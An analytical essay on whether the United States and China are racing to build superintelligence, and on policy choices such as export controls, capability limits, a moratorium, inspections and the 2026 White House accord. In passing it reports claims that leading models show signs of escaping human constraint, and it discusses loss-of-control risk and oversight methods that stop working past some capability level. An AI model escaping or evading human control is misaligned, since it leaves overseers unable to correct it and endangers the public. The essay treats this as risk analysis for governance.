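Two states are racing to ASI if each is trying to build it before the other and moves faster because of the other. Analysts can look for signs of this in stated aims, spending, secrecy, state direction of the work and each side's reactions to the other. Most of these signs are ambiguous. A government might subsidise data centres to raise productivity, and a company has to keep secrets from domestic competitors. Reactions are stronger evidence, because a state that changes its plans whenever its rival advances is competing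 with it.

A government has less reason to gamble on an untested system when it is competing to adopt AI than when it is racing to ASI. A country whose factories start using AI two years late loses about two years of benefits and can still catch up, but a country that comes second to ASI might never catch up if ASI is as powerful as some expect. Military adoption is a partial exception, since the US Department of War's January 2026 memorandum on it ranked delay as more dangerous than imperfect alignment. Competition to adopt AI can therefore raise the risks of both AI catastrophe and great-power war even if nobody is seeking ASI.

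### American aims and spending

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan and called winning "imperative" for the United States and its allies (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans seem to share this attitude. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios journalists, who found President Biden's senior officials "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from getting ahead in AI.

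The commission explicitly asked for AGI, but it can only advise, and private companies still lead AGI development. According to Rendall and colleagues, the administration's declared goal is "global AI dominance", which is less specific and could mean building the first ASI, having the best-selling models or having the most capable army.

President Trump's statements changed within weeks. In September 2026 he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 26 September, just after a three-day summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and likened warnings about AI to hoaxes. His reason for not cooperating with China was that "we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), which reproduces an Al Jazeera report. Yet the two governments agreed the same day to set up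 a dialogue on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

On 20 November, the day after another meeting with Xi, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail. Trump clearly values the American lead, but he also said in November that superintelligence "may be too super", and his remarks are poor evidence that he wants it soon.

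Heavy American spending on AI doesn't show that the United States is racing China. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a Chinese essay on AI governance, puts the planned size of Stargate, a data-centre project promoted by the US government, at $500 billion. That would be enough for a national race, but American AI companies compete with one another for customers, so they would probably spend heavily even if China had no AI industry.

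The best evidence of an American race to ASI comes from the AI companies' own strategy. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes how leading American companies expect AI to take over AI research and speed up its own development. OpenAI's Sam Altman has set 2028 as the target for fully automating AI research. If progress compounds, whoever starts first could pull far ahead. That gives companies a strong reason to hurry, but the reason is just as strong when their competitors are American as when they are Chinese.

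### Chinese plans and companies

Chinese plans have referred to something like AGI for almost a decade. According to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, the State Council's 2017 AI plan called for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In October 2018 Xi led a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, and urged scientists to move into unexplored areas of AI. The five-year plan of March 2026 calls on researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI.

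The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. Qian argues that this was a safe reading in 2017 but no longer is, because the 2026 plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. Still, the plan uses the verb "explore" for AGI, which is weak language for a country in a race, and AGI does not appear in the executive summary. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will transform everything.

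The Chinese government's more detailed work is on AI adoption. 证券时报's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, promised to refine plans for key industries under its "AI+" programme. Some prominent Chinese figures defend this priority. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has said that China uses AI for practical development problems, while the United States pursues AGI to answer philosophical questions.

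However, adoption and AGI may not be separate goals. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes developers in Wuhan who expect data from all human activity to help produce AGI. Wider use would then improve the AI and make it more useful. The Wire China says it is a misconception that Beijing's focus on deployment shows China is not AGI-pilled. This is a good reason not to infer a lack of ambition from adoption policy, though a city's development scheme is weak evidence of what the national leadership wants.

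Chinese companies are more explicit. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, the chief executive of Zhipu, also called Z.ai, says that AGI has been the company's long-term goal since its founding. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* recounts AGI-Next, a summit held by Zhipu and Tsinghua University in January 2026, where leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has predicted that AI will improve itself towards intelligence beyond what its training data contain. By November, jacquesthibs reports, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

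Many Chinese scientists expect a slower route to AGI than American companies do. In Qian's account, they expect AI to learn by acting in the physical world through robots, with each result helping to improve the next version. Hospitals, factories and streets can't run at the speed of software, so this process would be much slower than automated programming. If both countries are racing to AGI, they may therefore be pursuing different goals.

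But Chinese laboratories are already automating some AI research, as American ones are, without calling it a path to AGI. Qian cites the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute, which said in September 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Automating research is useful whatever a company believes about superintelligence, so these cases are better evidence of capability and effort than of intent. They are also a reason not to rely on official vocabulary, whether or not it mentions AGI. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an online community that calls itself the way to AGI but mostly follows ideas from Silicon Valley.

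### Chips and money

Sources differ on how much computing power China has. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper by a Chinese state institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, that puts China's share of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity at about 39 per cent and the United States' share at 31 per cent. Qian, by contrast, writes that Chinese AI companies face real limits on computing power.

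Both could be right, because a national total counts machines spread among many owners. It is a poor guide to how many advanced chips one laboratory can use to train one model, which matters more for reaching ASI first. Chinese developers also have less money. *Another glimpse of the Chinese AI scene* quotes the writer Irene Zhang, who describes most of them as far more "cash-constrained" than American companies, with state funds as major players. State funding is a sign of state direction, but it is also ordinary in Chinese industrial policy.

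Even so, Chinese developers have kept up fairly well. 周 reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked fourth among 189 models tested by the company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others could run it. DeepSeek and Zhipu published theirs too. A state that wanted a decisive lead from a secret model would be unlikely to allow this, though a competitor that was behind might publish its models to win customers and stop once it was ahead.

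### Chinese warnings about losing control

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, 青原 (2026) writes that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

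The warning is one sentence in a long essay. The essay calls for firm safety limits and for AI to stay under human control, but not for slower development. It suggests that countries first build trust through less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It also accuses unnamed countries of using export controls to split the world's AI industry. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may treat the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The essay is good evidence that the party allows public discussion of loss of control at a high level, but it offers little evidence about how fast the party's leaders want to develop AI.

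Earlier official statements were calmer. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that in September, after a week of alarming predictions from Silicon Valley, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering". The columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate worry is people using AI to tear society apart. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Leaders who believe this might see little need to race, but also little danger in doing so.

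The planning agency's promises of 3 November point towards regulation. An official, Wang Ruomeng, said the government would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems at every stage from development to use. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and flaws. They would also get transition periods and "sandboxes", where they could experiment under looser rules.

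It is too early to count this as restraint. In July the agency had already promised to speed up an AI law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). In November China still had no single national AI law, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). A law that could delay the release of a finished model would be much better evidence of restraint. Concern about safety doesn't rule out racing, since several American executives have warned of extinction while building ever more capable systems.

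### The case that the race is an American story

The sceptics accept that the countries compete but doubt that China is racing for artificial superintelligence (ASI). Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to ASI and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also cite Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, to support their view that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to beat the United States to ASI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a stronger claim, that the real race to AGI is among companies mostly headquartered in the United States.

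American conduct is also less consistent than American rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government sure that it was in a race for world dominance would be unlikely to sell its rival the main input for AI. They also see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race.

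Sceptics explain the race story partly by commercial interests, and some evidence supports them. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would harm the United States in an AGI race against China. The explanation fits the events of September 2026 less well. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and Altman and Elon Musk broadly agreed. Trump refused, arguing that critics wanted to stop American progress while the country was ahead of China. The race story now seems to influence policy even when companies that once benefited from it ask for a different policy.

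Talk of a race also appears in Chinese writing. Three days before Trump's refusal, the Chinese author 周 described fierce competition among governments, companies and research institutes, and an escalating contest over models. The essay still presents China's policy as giving equal weight to development and governance, and it does not describe a Chinese bid for ASI. As a sign of secrecy on the Chinese side, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States because of security concerns.

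In the most serious recent accusation, American officials say that Chinese companies have copied American models through large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

Even if the accusation is entirely true, it doesn't settle whether China is racing to ASI. Companies that copied on this scale were certainly trying hard to keep up, but any business that wanted a cheap, competitive product would have the same motive. Distillation works by learning from a better model, so it can keep a company close behind the leader but is a poor way to overtake it. If Chinese laboratories did depend heavily on distillation, their models' test results would overstate what the laboratories could do on their own, and an American slowdown would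 slow them too.

The evidence that Chinese companies are racing to build AGI is moderately strong, but the evidence that the Chinese state is doing so is weak. The evidence that either is racing to build ASI is also weak. jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", which fits most of their statements. However, much of this evidence comes from public documents, and a government planning to surprise its rival would not announce its plan.

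### How belief in a race can start one

A government that believes it is in a race may start one by acting on that belief, even if neither side lies or wants a race at first. Suppose American officials think China is racing, so they restrict its access to chips and push American companies to move faster. Chinese officials see this as an attempt to hold China back, and spend more on domestic chips and leading models. American officials then take this spending as proof that they were right.

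Some early stages of this process are already visible. The *Qiushi* essay blames export controls and exclusive groups of countries for a continuing loss of trust between the great powers, which it says makes cooperation on military AI harder. 周 interprets Stargate as an attempt to secure the American advantage. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. A late start could make things worse, because a government suddenly convinced of AGI's importance would have more catching up to do. Qian quotes the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who fears dangerous outcomes for this reason.

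A mistaken belief can also do harm without changing the rival's behaviour. The United States continued its atomic bomb project after Germany had given up on building a bomb, and an AI project could likewise cut its testing to beat a competitor that was years behind or not competing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress. When DeepSeek's model alarmed investors in 2025, many called it a "Sputnik moment", but later analysis suggested that observers could have predicted the model's performance from existing trends.

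### Observations that would tell the two readings apart

New evidence is useful only if it would be much more likely under one reading than under the other. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China's government is racing to ASI. All the figures here are invented. China then builds a huge data centre, which the analyst would expect with a probability of 95 per cent if China were racing and 80 per cent if it only wanted to spread AI through its economy. The chance that it is racing becomes

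(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 34%

Suppose instead that China's leading companies all stop publishing their best models at the government's request. If the probability of this is 60 per cent when the two countries are racing and 10 per cent when they are not, the chance that they are racing rises from 30 to 72 per cent (0.18/0.25). A change in publishing rules should therefore move the estimate much more than news about data centres, which should hardly move it.

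*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that intelligence analysts track data centres' electricity use, chip smuggling, and the most important Chinese companies and researchers. These indicators would reveal a concentrated effort better than total spending does. The table applies the same reasoning to several developments outsiders could observe.

| Development | More likely in a race to ASI | More likely in competition to adopt AI |
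|---|---|---|
| Use of scarce chips | The state assigns most of them to one or two laboratories for training | Many companies get them, mainly to serve users |
| Publication of models | Companies keep their best models secret | Companies keep publishing models close to their best |
| Researchers | Leading scientists stop publishing and travelling | They keep attending international meetings |
| The promised AI law | It exempts leading laboratories | It can hold back a finished model |
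| Response to an American slowdown | China speeds up to take the lead | China keeps to its existing plans |

China's response to an American slowdown would be the most informative evidence, but the United States would have to slow down to observe it. Even then, Chinese companies that depended on distilling American models might slow down because they had less to copy, and an American analyst could mistake this for restraint.

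The same tests apply to the United States. If American companies feared China more than one another, they would have good reason to pool their chips and staff, but they now compete for both. A government programme that merged the leading laboratories would be strong evidence of a national race, and Chinese officials would probably see it that way too.

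## The policy choice between acceleration and restraint

Governments have to decide how fast to let AI develop, whether or not anyone is racing. They can race for a lead, deny chips to a rival, prepare for shocks without changing the pace, agree on limits to what AI systems may do, or halt the most advanced work. A country can do the first three alone, but they do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and racing adds to it. Agreed limits or a halt could reduce both that risk and the risk of war, but only if rival governments accept inspections, and none has yet done so.

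### Racing for a lead to spend on safety

In essays from June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of misalignment is a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues quote his central claim that a healthy lead over China would give the United States "room to maneuver", because it could "cash in" part of the lead by doing extra work on alignment at the most dangerous stage. The United States would then use its strength to set up an international safety regime for ASI. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay that opposes this kind of strategy, notes that RAND and Anthropic's Dario Amodei call it the "entente". In Amodei's version, a coalition of democracies seeks a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily.

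*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) gives a more recent version for companies. Alexander would prefer a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. If that fails, the developers who take alignment seriously should stop together just short of superintelligence, for as long as their joint lead over the next developer lasts. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research and release a system just before the others caught up. Stopping that late would let them do the research with the most capable AI available. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but defends it as a backup, disagreeing with people who think each company has a duty to stop even if others carry on.

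Whether a race leaves more time for safety depends on the size of the lead it produces. Suppose that at an ordinary pace a country would reach the brink of superintelligence in 24 months, and that in the last six its AI systems would triple the value of each month's safety research. By then it would have done the equivalent of 36 months' research (18 + 6 × 3). If racing doubled the pace, it would have done only half as much, the equivalent of 18 months. To make up the other 18, it would need a six-month lead in which it could pause at the brink and do safety research at triple value. A lead of less than three months would never be enough, however much AI systems raised the value of late research. These figures are invented, but Alexander's own examples of a lead are six months and two months. The arithmetic is an argument against starting a race to gain a lead, but not against using an existing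 lead to pause for safety research.

Racing to build ASI raises the risk of war by giving a rival a motive for preventive attack. It also raises the risk of losing control of AI during the race, and that risk falls again only if the leader stops in time. To do so, the leader must get far enough ahead, recognise when it is close to losing control, and be willing to stop. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would be willing, pointing out that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether ASI would be aligned.

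Sarah Kreps bases her case for speed on the risk of war rather than on alignment. She argues that faster progress would shorten the uncertain period before AGI. Writing with colleagues, she compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises, including those in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI to stabilize relations once it exists, because leaders could use it to simulate the effects of a blockade or forecast how an adversary might interpret a move.

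Kreps thinks rivals would need to see only signs of progress such as published test results and computing power, not one another's code. But she concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Cold War history supports visibility better than speed, because satellite photographs, not faster missile production, ended the missile gap. A slow programme that rivals could observe might reassure them as much as a fast one. Hurrying also helps less if full AGI is closer than the 15 to 30 years Kreps expects, since speed would then shorten the period of uncertainty by much less. She considers false outputs that could mislead leaders but not systems that escape control, so her case for speed addresses only the danger of war.

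### The case against racing

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against a country's own interest, even if it wins. With Matthew Rendall, they later organised the case around the risks that the country will lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds.

At most one side can win an AI race, and it might not be the United States. Racing may also help a rival, which could steal the leading model. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would keep out the best-resourced state hackers. Coming first might not be decisive either. If each generation of AI is only a little better than the last, a country with AI at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

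The second risk is war. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to automate militaries, which would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might automate its launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Hackers might also secretly compromise one side's forces before a crisis, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

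The third risk is loss of control, which would leave no country the winner. A race makes this more likely by taking time, money and people away from safety research. Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on that research and for the public to debate the danger. Developers will also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

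Advocates of racing can reply that safety research will keep pace, because more capable AI systems are both better subjects for it and better researchers. *Against racing to AGI* responds with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares what a developer can build safely with what it has built. When tests show that the developer's systems are about to exceed what it can build safely, it has to stop. If competition makes stopping impossible, racing weakens the safety research its advocates rely on, because the tests lose much of their value, and so do oversight methods that work only up to a certain level of capability.

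Alignment would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. The others are misuse of an obedient AGI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Reducing these risks requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to develop however good the technology is.

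Rendall and colleagues find further gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. It seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate China or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but Katzke and Futerman warn that this could also happen in the United States.

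*Against racing to AGI* summarises its argument as a series of changes to one state's payoffs. The numbers are meant only to show how the state ranks the outcomes.

| View of the race | Neither races | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A lead may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
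| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a trust dilemma. The payoffs in the third row do not yet justify restraint. A state gains nothing by holding back if its rival does too, and loses if its rival races, so it needs to be certain that the rival will hold back. In the last row, a state should hold back if it is more than one-third sure that its rival will. The case for restraint therefore depends mostly on the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety rules and a lower risk of war. It would be much weaker if the two states refrained from racing but achieved nothing else together.

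Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that the payoffs don't reflect how much worse human extinction may be than domination by a rival. Accounting for this could strengthen the case for restraint. If joining a race raised the risk of extinction enough, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing.

### The fear of a less careful rival

The usual objection to restraint is that if the United States slows down, a less careful China will develop advanced AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that restraint makes a rival less likely to do so by giving it less reason to fear domination. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

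The disagreement depends on how likely China is to race if the United States holds back, and on how bad Americans think a controlled Chinese ASI would be. Suppose, as an invented example, that if the United States races, China does too, and the United States wins 70 per cent of the time. An American winner has a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its ASI, and a Chinese winner 35 per cent. The overall risk of losing control is 24.5 per cent (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.35). If the United States holds back and China races alone, under less pressure, the risk is 30 per cent. If both hold back, it is 5 per cent. American restraint is therefore safer unless China is more than 78 per cent likely to race anyway. If Americans also consider a Chinese ASI that stays under control half as bad as a loss of control, the threshold falls to 49 per cent.

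Someone who worries only about AI escaping control would need to be quite sure that China intends to race to ASI before favouring a race, while someone who also fears Chinese dominance could favour one with much less certainty. The public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to ASI is weak, which favours restraint in both cases. Official statements from the two governments also give little reason to assume that China would be less careful, though they don't show what a laboratory would do when close to building ASI.

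The threshold also depends on how bad it would be to come second. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* contrasts the view that rivals would invest and imitate until an early lead in AGI disappeared with the view that the leader would make its advantage permanent. Bauschard asks advocates to specify which capabilities a lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. Bauschard adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, there would be little reason to assume the United States still controlled it. The fear that a rival would be careless is therefore a good reason to avoid falling far behind, but a much weaker reason to speed up.

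### Export controls

Export controls on chips are meant to slow a rival without slowing anyone at home. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The policy assumes that computing power will stay scarce and important. But if better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, and both countries have these methods, then a country with 1/*r* of its rival's computing power is behind by

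delay in years = ln *r* / ln *g*

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that *g* is about six. At that value, controls that left Chinese developers with a tenth of American developers' computing power would keep them about 1.3 years behind, while controls that left them with a third would keep them about seven months behind. Theft and distillation would shorten these delays. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that controls can prevent rough parity, citing DeepSeek's success.

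A delay of this size would reduce the risk of losing control of AI only if American companies used it to work on safety. They compete mainly with one another, so they might not. Export controls probably have a worse effect on the risk of war, because they leave China with less to lose from a conflict over Taiwan and have already damaged trust. Supporters can reply that the controls give Washington bargaining power, since it could offer chips in return for inspections. But it loses that power if it relaxes the controls sale by sale, as it did with Nvidia's H200.

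### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller of RAND reject the choice between racing and slowing down. Under their strategy, AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they change. The strategy aims to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The missile submarine, which could survive a surprise attack, is an obvious parallel. Rideout resembles Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, but a government could adopt Rideout without any promise from a rival.

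Rideout should reduce the risk of war. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that most measures to protect AI projects add little offensive power, so they give a rival little reason to feel less secure. He considers the ability to identify an attacker useful under any strategy. However, rideout reduces efficiency, and companies may resist paying for protection they don't think they need. It also conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which requires states to leave their projects vulnerable to sabotage.

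The strategy does little directly to prevent loss of control over AI. It might ease the pressure to hurry, since a country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less need to achieve one first. But a government would still need separate rules to make developers careful.

Rideout assumes that no early lead becomes permanent. If the first state to reach AGI could make its lead permanent, another country might survive the transition but never catch up. Jackson answers that resilience is a competitive advantage, but that advantage changes who wins only if accidents cancel out nearly all the benefits of AI. A better reply is that Rideout doesn't require anyone to slow down, so a country that adopted it would give up little beyond the cost of protection.

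### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

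Such limits would reduce both dangers if American and Chinese developers both kept to them. Developers would have to show that they could control their systems before each advance, and neither country could suddenly gain power. If only American companies complied, the limits would do less to prevent a loss of control and could shrink the American lead.

All this assumes that companies can agree on how to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, then

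perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better. The measure is attractive because it reduces capability to one number that a developer can calculate from any suitable text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting text. That shift could work against the limit's safety purpose, since OpenAI paused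 its largest planned reinforcement learning run after the Hugging Face incident.

Outsiders would have made serious mistakes if they had tried to police a limit on training compute. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of its training compute have usually been too high. An agreement that combined several measures would be harder to game than one that relied on a single measure, but enforcing it would still require access to the developers' own data.

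### A moratorium

A moratorium would stop development beyond a fixed point. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and set of recommendations from July 2026, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The world also deliberately enters "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could presumably destroy the other's computing capacity if the deal broke down.

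A moratorium would, while it held, reduce the risk of losing control more than any other course, because nobody would be building the most dangerous systems. It would also reduce the fear of a rival's sudden leap. But a state that cheated while others complied would gain more from such a leap, so suspicion of cheating could cause a crisis or even an attack. The case for a permanent ban is also weaker than the case for a pause, because slow, careful development does better in the models of the race than giving up ASI altogether.

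Rendall and colleagues question whether states could verify a moratorium or would accept the monitoring. Even if they did both, better algorithms would keep reducing the hardware a project needs. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 460 in three years and 13 in five. Supporters can answer that a moratorium would slow this progress too, because researchers develop better methods partly through large experiments. But if states also published all their research, as in *AI 2040*, anyone with a hidden data centre would have the best known methods. A moratorium could gain valuable years for safety research, but it is unlikely to be permanent.

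Rendall and colleagues see more hope in joint safety research, which might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail. A first step would be to bring Chinese experts into existing international forums. This research would be especially useful if attempts at a moratorium failed, because better safeguards help states that are already racing.

### What inspectors would have to check

To verify a limit or a moratorium, inspectors would need to know who has advanced chips, what is in the large data centres, and what developers do in their training runs. Few factories make the most advanced chips, so states could register each chip as it leaves. A register that started now would miss the chips that companies have already sold or smuggled.

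Large data centres are relatively easy to find, and inspectors could watch many of them without anyone's permission. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, and Kreps suggests using patterns of energy use to verify development. These methods are feasible now, but they show only how much computing a site could do, not what it is doing.

Training runs are much harder to check. An inspector would need to learn how much computing power a run used and whether the developer carried out the promised safety tests, which could require access to trade or military secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this as a central obstacle to verification. Researchers have proposed mechanisms built into chips that could confirm compliance while revealing less, but states can't yet rely on them. Reinforcement learning would also make it harder to enforce a rule that banned large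 training runs but allowed commercial services, because a model practising tasks uses chips in much the same way as a model serving customers.

Imperfect inspections can work, provided they find a secret project before it succeeds. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each month, they will catch a project that takes a year 72 per cent of the time, but one that takes three months only 27 per cent of the time. Limits on chips therefore help even when they don't prevent cheating, because they slow it down. Detection also has to have consequences, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for enforcement, with severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

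### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe think traditional arms control will not work for AI. Writing in Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look alike and the technology runs through the whole economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would have to examine systems closely to tell the uses apart, but AI is so widely used that a close examination would reveal too much. Nuclear inspections reveal less, since a visit to a power plant shows little about a country's conventional forces.

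Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware and separate networks, and require the systems' decisions to be easier to explain. They would make access to military AI conditional on following the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls nuclear exports. The United States and the Soviet Union made long-range missiles and space rockets easier to tell apart in a similar way. They deployed the two in much the same way in the 1960s, but by the 1970s they had moved the missiles into underground silos.

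Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as higher prices, government support and access to markets. The American chemical industry stood to lose up to $600 million a year if it was excluded from markets regulated under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The cartel would mainly reduce the risk of war, by making military build-ups more visible. It would do little to prevent loss of control, because a civilian laboratory could lose control of a system that met all the cartel's rules. A state hiding a weapon could also leave out the watermark. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early rules make later concealment harder, as nuclear safeguards did for Iran. They also say that success requires that any secret lead be short, that cheating bring only limited gains, and that the first state to reach AGI be unable to eliminate its rivals. A cartel would therefore work best when states had little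 to gain from racing anyway.

### Agreements and offers in 2026

Amodei called for a slowdown in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", but this was only an appeal to the leading laboratories. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call more cautiously than Altman and Musk did.

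On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation.

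The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by 31 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for board reviews. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

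Outside auditors could reduce the risk of losing control of AI if companies gave them enough access and acted on their findings. But the accord does not limit AI capabilities, so it does little to slow a race or reduce the risk of war.

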